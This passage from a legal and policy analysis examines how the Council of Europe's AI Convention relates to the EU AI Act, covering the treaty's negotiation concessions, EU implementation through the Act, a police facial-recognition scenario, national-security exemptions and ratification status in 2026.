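A weaker treaty left people in the EU no worse off only where the AI Act already protected them as much as a stricter treaty would have. Where it did not, they lost a chance to fill the gap, which the treaty was meant to do as a complement to the Act. People in the Council of Europe's non-EU members had more to lose because they could rely much less on the Act.

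There is still a good case for the EU's choice. The Council of Europe had been considering a general "framework" treaty since 2020, well before the Commission had a mandate. CAHAI's feasibility study gave three reasons for this format: detailed rules might be premature, more states would agree to general ones, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. Hoxtell points out that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime has remained relevant for decades partly because it does not depend on particular technologies.

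General wording can also protect people in ways that detailed rules do not. Stoyanova notes that an AI system in a sensitive field such as asylum can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The treaty has no high-risk category and therefore no such exemption. Stoyanova also expects the treaty's principles to help develop human rights law on AI, although she concludes that negotiators reduced the level of protection overall.

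The European Data Protection Supervisor was more critical, warning in March 2024 that the draft's general and largely declarative provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently. It regretted the absence of "red lines" and called the draft a "missed opportunity". The Supervisor had representatives in the EU's own delegation, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty.

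Under the loose wording of Article 15(2), governments must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with AI, and only "as appropriate for the context". Stoyanova points out that people can hardly challenge the use of a system if they never learn it was involved.

EU governments had more power over the trade-off between a stricter treaty and American membership than the public argument with Washington suggests. They held most of the votes in the CAI, while the Americans could refuse to sign a stricter text but could not vote it down. Those EU governments that preferred a wider membership were deciding how much strictness to give up for an American signature.

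The concessions now look to be worth less than European negotiators hoped. Hoxtell judged in November 2025 that the United States was highly unlikely to ratify the treaty under President Trump, in which case Europe will have weakened the text for a country that may never be bound by it. Negotiators could not have known this in March 2024, and the concessions were also for Canada and Japan, which had wanted the opt-in too and signed in 2025.

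## Whether the treaty is a floor or a complement in EU law

Once the text was settled, the debate turned to what the treaty would change inside the EU. The European Commission expected it to change very little. In the memorandum to its June 2025 ratification proposal, the Commission called the treaty "a common minimum standard" that leaves parties free to give people more protection. It wanted to implement the treaty entirely through the AI Act and other EU laws.

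The treaty clearly sets a floor, a level of protection that a party may exceed but not go below. Whether EU law already meets it has to be checked duty by duty, because a law can be stricter than the treaty on most points and still fall short on a few. Even if EU law meets the floor today, the treaty still matters for people in the EU if legislators later weaken that law, and a treaty can bring outside scrutiny that the law lacks.

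In the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), the co-rapporteurs José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha call the treaty an "international baseline" and find that EU law already provides higher and more detailed protection. As an example, they note that the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, while the treaty has no explicit rule on human oversight. The Act also bans some uses outright, while the treaty only requires parties to assess whether a ban is needed.

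In a letter attached to the recommendation, the Parliament's culture committee wrote that the treaty "complements" the Act by providing the external dimension of EU policy. This is closer to von der Leyen's idea of an AI Act that goes global than to the NGOs' 2022 argument, which was about protection the Act did not offer.

### Who may exceed the minimum

Article 22 provides that nothing in the treaty limits "the possibility for a Party to grant a wider measure of protection". The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the treaty in April 2026, states that "only the Union should become a party", so the member states will not be parties themselves. The freedom in Article 22 therefore belongs to the EU, and EU law determines how much of it the member states can use.

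The AI Act leaves member states little room to set their own rules. Much of it is full harmonisation, so member states may not set looser or stricter rules on the same matter unless the Act allows it. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to.

Suppose Spain required letting agencies to publish a human rights assessment before using AI to screen tenants. The Act imposes few obligations on these agencies because tenant screening is not on its list of high-risk uses. Spain's rule could still be unlawful as an unauthorised restriction on the use of AI. In that case, the Act would set a ceiling on the protection Spain could require, and Article 22 of the Convention would not remove it.

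The Act allows stricter national rules in some areas. Member states may adopt laws that protect workers better and restrict police use of facial recognition more tightly than the Act does. The Council describes the Act's rules as only "generally" based on full harmonisation, so the extent of that harmonisation is open to argument.

Article 27(2) is the disconnection clause that the Commission had sought since 2022. It requires parties that are EU members to apply EU rules "in their mutual relations", without prejudice to the treaty's object and purpose or to its full application with other parties. It contains no declaration that EU law is sufficient. It is also poorly suited to a human rights treaty, because governments' duties under such a treaty are mostly to people rather than to each other. The clause currently applies to no one because no member state is a party.

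Article 3 of the Council's decision has more practical effect. Under it, the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively through" the AI Act and any other parts of the EU acquis that apply. The acquis is the existing body of EU law, and the Council mentions data protection, non-discrimination, political advertising and product liability. The treaty allows a party to rely on laws it already has, since most of its articles require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. But the word "exclusively" seems to rule out national laws implementing the treaty, even on points EU law does not cover.

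The Council cannot reduce the treaty's own requirements in this way. Under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and its member states, and the EU's Court of Justice ranks them above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. Once the treaty is in force, courts will have to read the Act consistently with it as far as the Act's wording permits. It is doubtful that this will help anyone much, because a duty to adopt "measures to respect human dignity" is probably too vague for a person to rely on directly in court. This supports Fanucci's doubts about enforceability.

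### Facial recognition at a protest

Suppose a woman joins a peaceful march in an EU capital, and the police use facial recognition to find out who she is.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must permit it, and a court or an independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. The police could not legally scan the march just to learn who was there.

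The rules for recorded footage are looser. Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, but the crime does not have to be serious. The police must request approval within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The EU has postponed this rule from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then the police must follow older data protection law, which allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. The Act's rules on police facial recognition do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part, because both countries have opt-outs from EU justice policy.

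The AI Convention would cover the police fully, as a public authority, once it is in force. It would not ban the scan or require a judge's approval. The European Commission annexed the treaty's text to its proposal, and four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 11 requires effective safeguards for the woman's privacy and personal data.
- Article 14 requires that she can complain to a competent authority, and that the information available is enough for her to contest a decision based on the match.
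- Article 16 requires the state to assess and reduce the risks to human rights, with testing before first use "where appropriate".
- Article 5(2) requires measures that "seek to protect" people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

Parona singles out the treaty's Article 5 as having no equivalent in the AI Act. It may be the provision most relevant to a protester, although it uses "seek to", the kind of phrase ECNL mocked.

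The European Convention on Human Rights already applies, and it requires that identifying her be necessary in a democratic society. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the police had apparently used facial recognition to identify and then find a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The Strasbourg court held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, and did not accept that a peaceful demonstrator's minor offence justified such an intrusive technology.

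EU law is therefore the most specific about when the police may scan a crowd, and the AI Convention would add most to what the woman can do afterwards. The claim that EU law already meets the Convention's minimum is plausible here, but it depends on a combination of EU laws, and one of the relevant rules does not yet apply.

Now suppose the domestic intelligence service runs the same search because it suspects foreign agents are organising the march. If it uses the system exclusively for national security, the AI Act does not apply. The state does not have to apply the AI Convention either, although the treaty records an "understanding" that the service will respect international human rights law. EU law meets the treaty's minimum in this case only because the treaty requires almost nothing here.

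The European Convention on Human Rights has no such exemption. National security can justify interfering with private life, but only under a clear law and with safeguards against abuse. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), on bulk interception of communications, the Strasbourg court required independent authorisation at the outset, followed by supervision and independent review. It would probably take a similar approach to mass facial recognition. But an intelligence service is unlikely to tell the woman about the search, so she may never have reason to bring a case.

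Fanucci's criticism of the national security exemption is strongest in this second situation, because a treaty that covered intelligence services could have given her rights that EU law does not. The EU has since made the gap harder to close. The treaty says that a party "shall not be required" to apply it to national security, which leaves a party free to do so. The Council of the European Union restates this as a plain exclusion and leaves out the understanding about human rights. It also tells the Commission not to discuss such activities or take a position on them in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty.

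The European Commission wrote, in its legal argument that the treaty and the Act overlap, that both exclude AI activities "exclusively related to" national security. The treaty's exemption is in fact wider.

### A product law as the vehicle for a rights treaty

In *Retroactive Implementation*, De Conca argues that the AI Act is the wrong instrument for implementing the treaty because product-safety law should deal with hazards that technical and procedural measures can control, such as a machine that overheats. Those measures often can't control human rights violations. For example, the welfare office described earlier could use well-tested, well-documented software and still unfairly refuse someone a benefit. De Conca adds that the Act relies heavily on technical standards and companies' own compliance systems, gives individuals no rights, and offers few remedies, all of them under public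 law.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty's text a month before the EU formally adopted the Act, so the further objection that the Act came first is only partly right. But nobody designed the Act to implement the treaty.

Parona sees many of the same differences but considers a complementary reading "not only possible, but rather necessary", above all for enforcement at national level. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the treaty has no equivalent. Parona also corrects the view that the Act gives individuals no rights. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, and Article 85 lets them complain to a market surveillance authority. Both rights are narrow, and a complaint does not guarantee the person any redress.

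Parona is closer to De Conca on standards. The Act leaves private bodies to work out the details of many of its requirements and often lets companies assess their own conformity. Parona finds this approach "alien" to the treaty's principles.

Complying with the Act may not be enough to comply with the treaty. Parona, drawing on Presno Linera and Meuwese, distinguishes obligations of means, which a company or authority meets by following the right steps, from obligations of result. The Act contains both kinds, while the treaty contains essentially obligations of result. A police force could carry out every assessment and keep every record that the Act requires and still violate a protester's rights, and the state would then have to answer for that violation under the treaty.

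The Commission can reply that it never proposed to rely on the AI Act alone. EU data protection law gives people rights of access and a route to court, and equality law prohibits several kinds of discrimination. This answers much of De Conca's case well, but in making it the Commission concedes that the Act is not enough alone. EU equality law also has gaps. Outside employment, it does not generally prohibit discrimination on grounds of religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, so a customer whom an AI system treats unfairly on one of these grounds may depend on national law, which the "exclusively" clause does not mention.

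Having the EU as the only party could weaken the treaty's requirement on remedies. Article 14(1) requires remedies "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", meaning the party's obligations. Every member state has accepted the European Convention on Human Rights, but the EU has not joined it. Read literally, the clause could therefore require less of the EU than it would have required of France or Poland. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights reduces this problem because it guarantees an effective remedy, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law.

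De Conca's argument would help ECNL's case for complementarity, but it should not be credited to ECNL or Fanucci. Their 2024 criticisms of the treaty did not address how the EU would implement it.

### The EU's promise on private companies

The EU has chosen the stricter of the two options Article 3 offers for private companies. In a declaration attached to the Council's decision, it commits to applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private actors. PACE had urged this, and the commitment answers part of Fanucci's complaint about a double standard, at least for the EU.

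The EU's wording is narrower than Norway's. Norway declared that it "shall apply" those chapters to the activities of private actors, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU will apply them to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, while the treaty's term, "activities within the lifecycle", also covers design and development. The EU will apply the chapters "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and other EU law "may also apply".

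For a bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants, the difference may be small, because the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. The letting agency is a harder case, because the EU has promised to apply the treaty's rules on remedies and risk assessment to it through the Act, which contains few rules for such a system. Unless other EU law fills the gap, the EU will only partly keep that promise. Ukraine, by contrast, was open about doing less and declared that it would take "other appropriate measures".

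### Ratified by the EU but not in force

The treaty passed easily through the European Parliament. Its two lead committees backed ratification in January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament gave its consent on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its record of the procedure. The co-rapporteurs declared that they had used input from two interest groups, Apple and a Spanish digital industry association. They listed no NGOs, but NGOs may still have offered input, since the list covers only contributions that the rapporteurs say they included.

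The Council adopted its decision on 21 April, and the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe announced. By the end of June 2026, the treaty had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it. No one else appears to have ratified it since.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. Because the EU has decided that its 27 members should stay out, those three must come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members. Fifteen of these have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Even if the four missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

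If it does, the EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the treaty. The other 20 signatories would have 20 votes if all of them ratified. The EU would then be well placed to promote readings of the treaty that match the AI Act, although the parties must first agree on the voting rules by consensus. If the EU does not get its 27 votes, the Council wants the Commission to propose letting member states join alongside the EU. If they joined, Article 27(2) would apply, and each government would have to report on its own conduct.

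The EU intends to implement the treaty through the AI Act, but amendments in 2026 delayed much of the Act. The main duties for listed high-risk uses, such as policing, welfare, recruitment and credit, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendments did not delay the bans in Article 5, which have applied since February 2025.

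One of the postponed duties is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some companies must carry out before they use certain high-risk systems. The Parliament's co-rapporteurs had called it a "particularly important bridge" between the Act and the treaty. If the treaty had already been in force, it would not necessarily have prevented the delay, since its duties are general and other EU laws still apply. But the EU would have had to explain in its reports how it was assessing the systems' risks in the meantime. If a welfare office's AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit in December 2026, that person cannot rely on the treaty or the Act's main high-risk safeguards, and must turn to data protection law, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.
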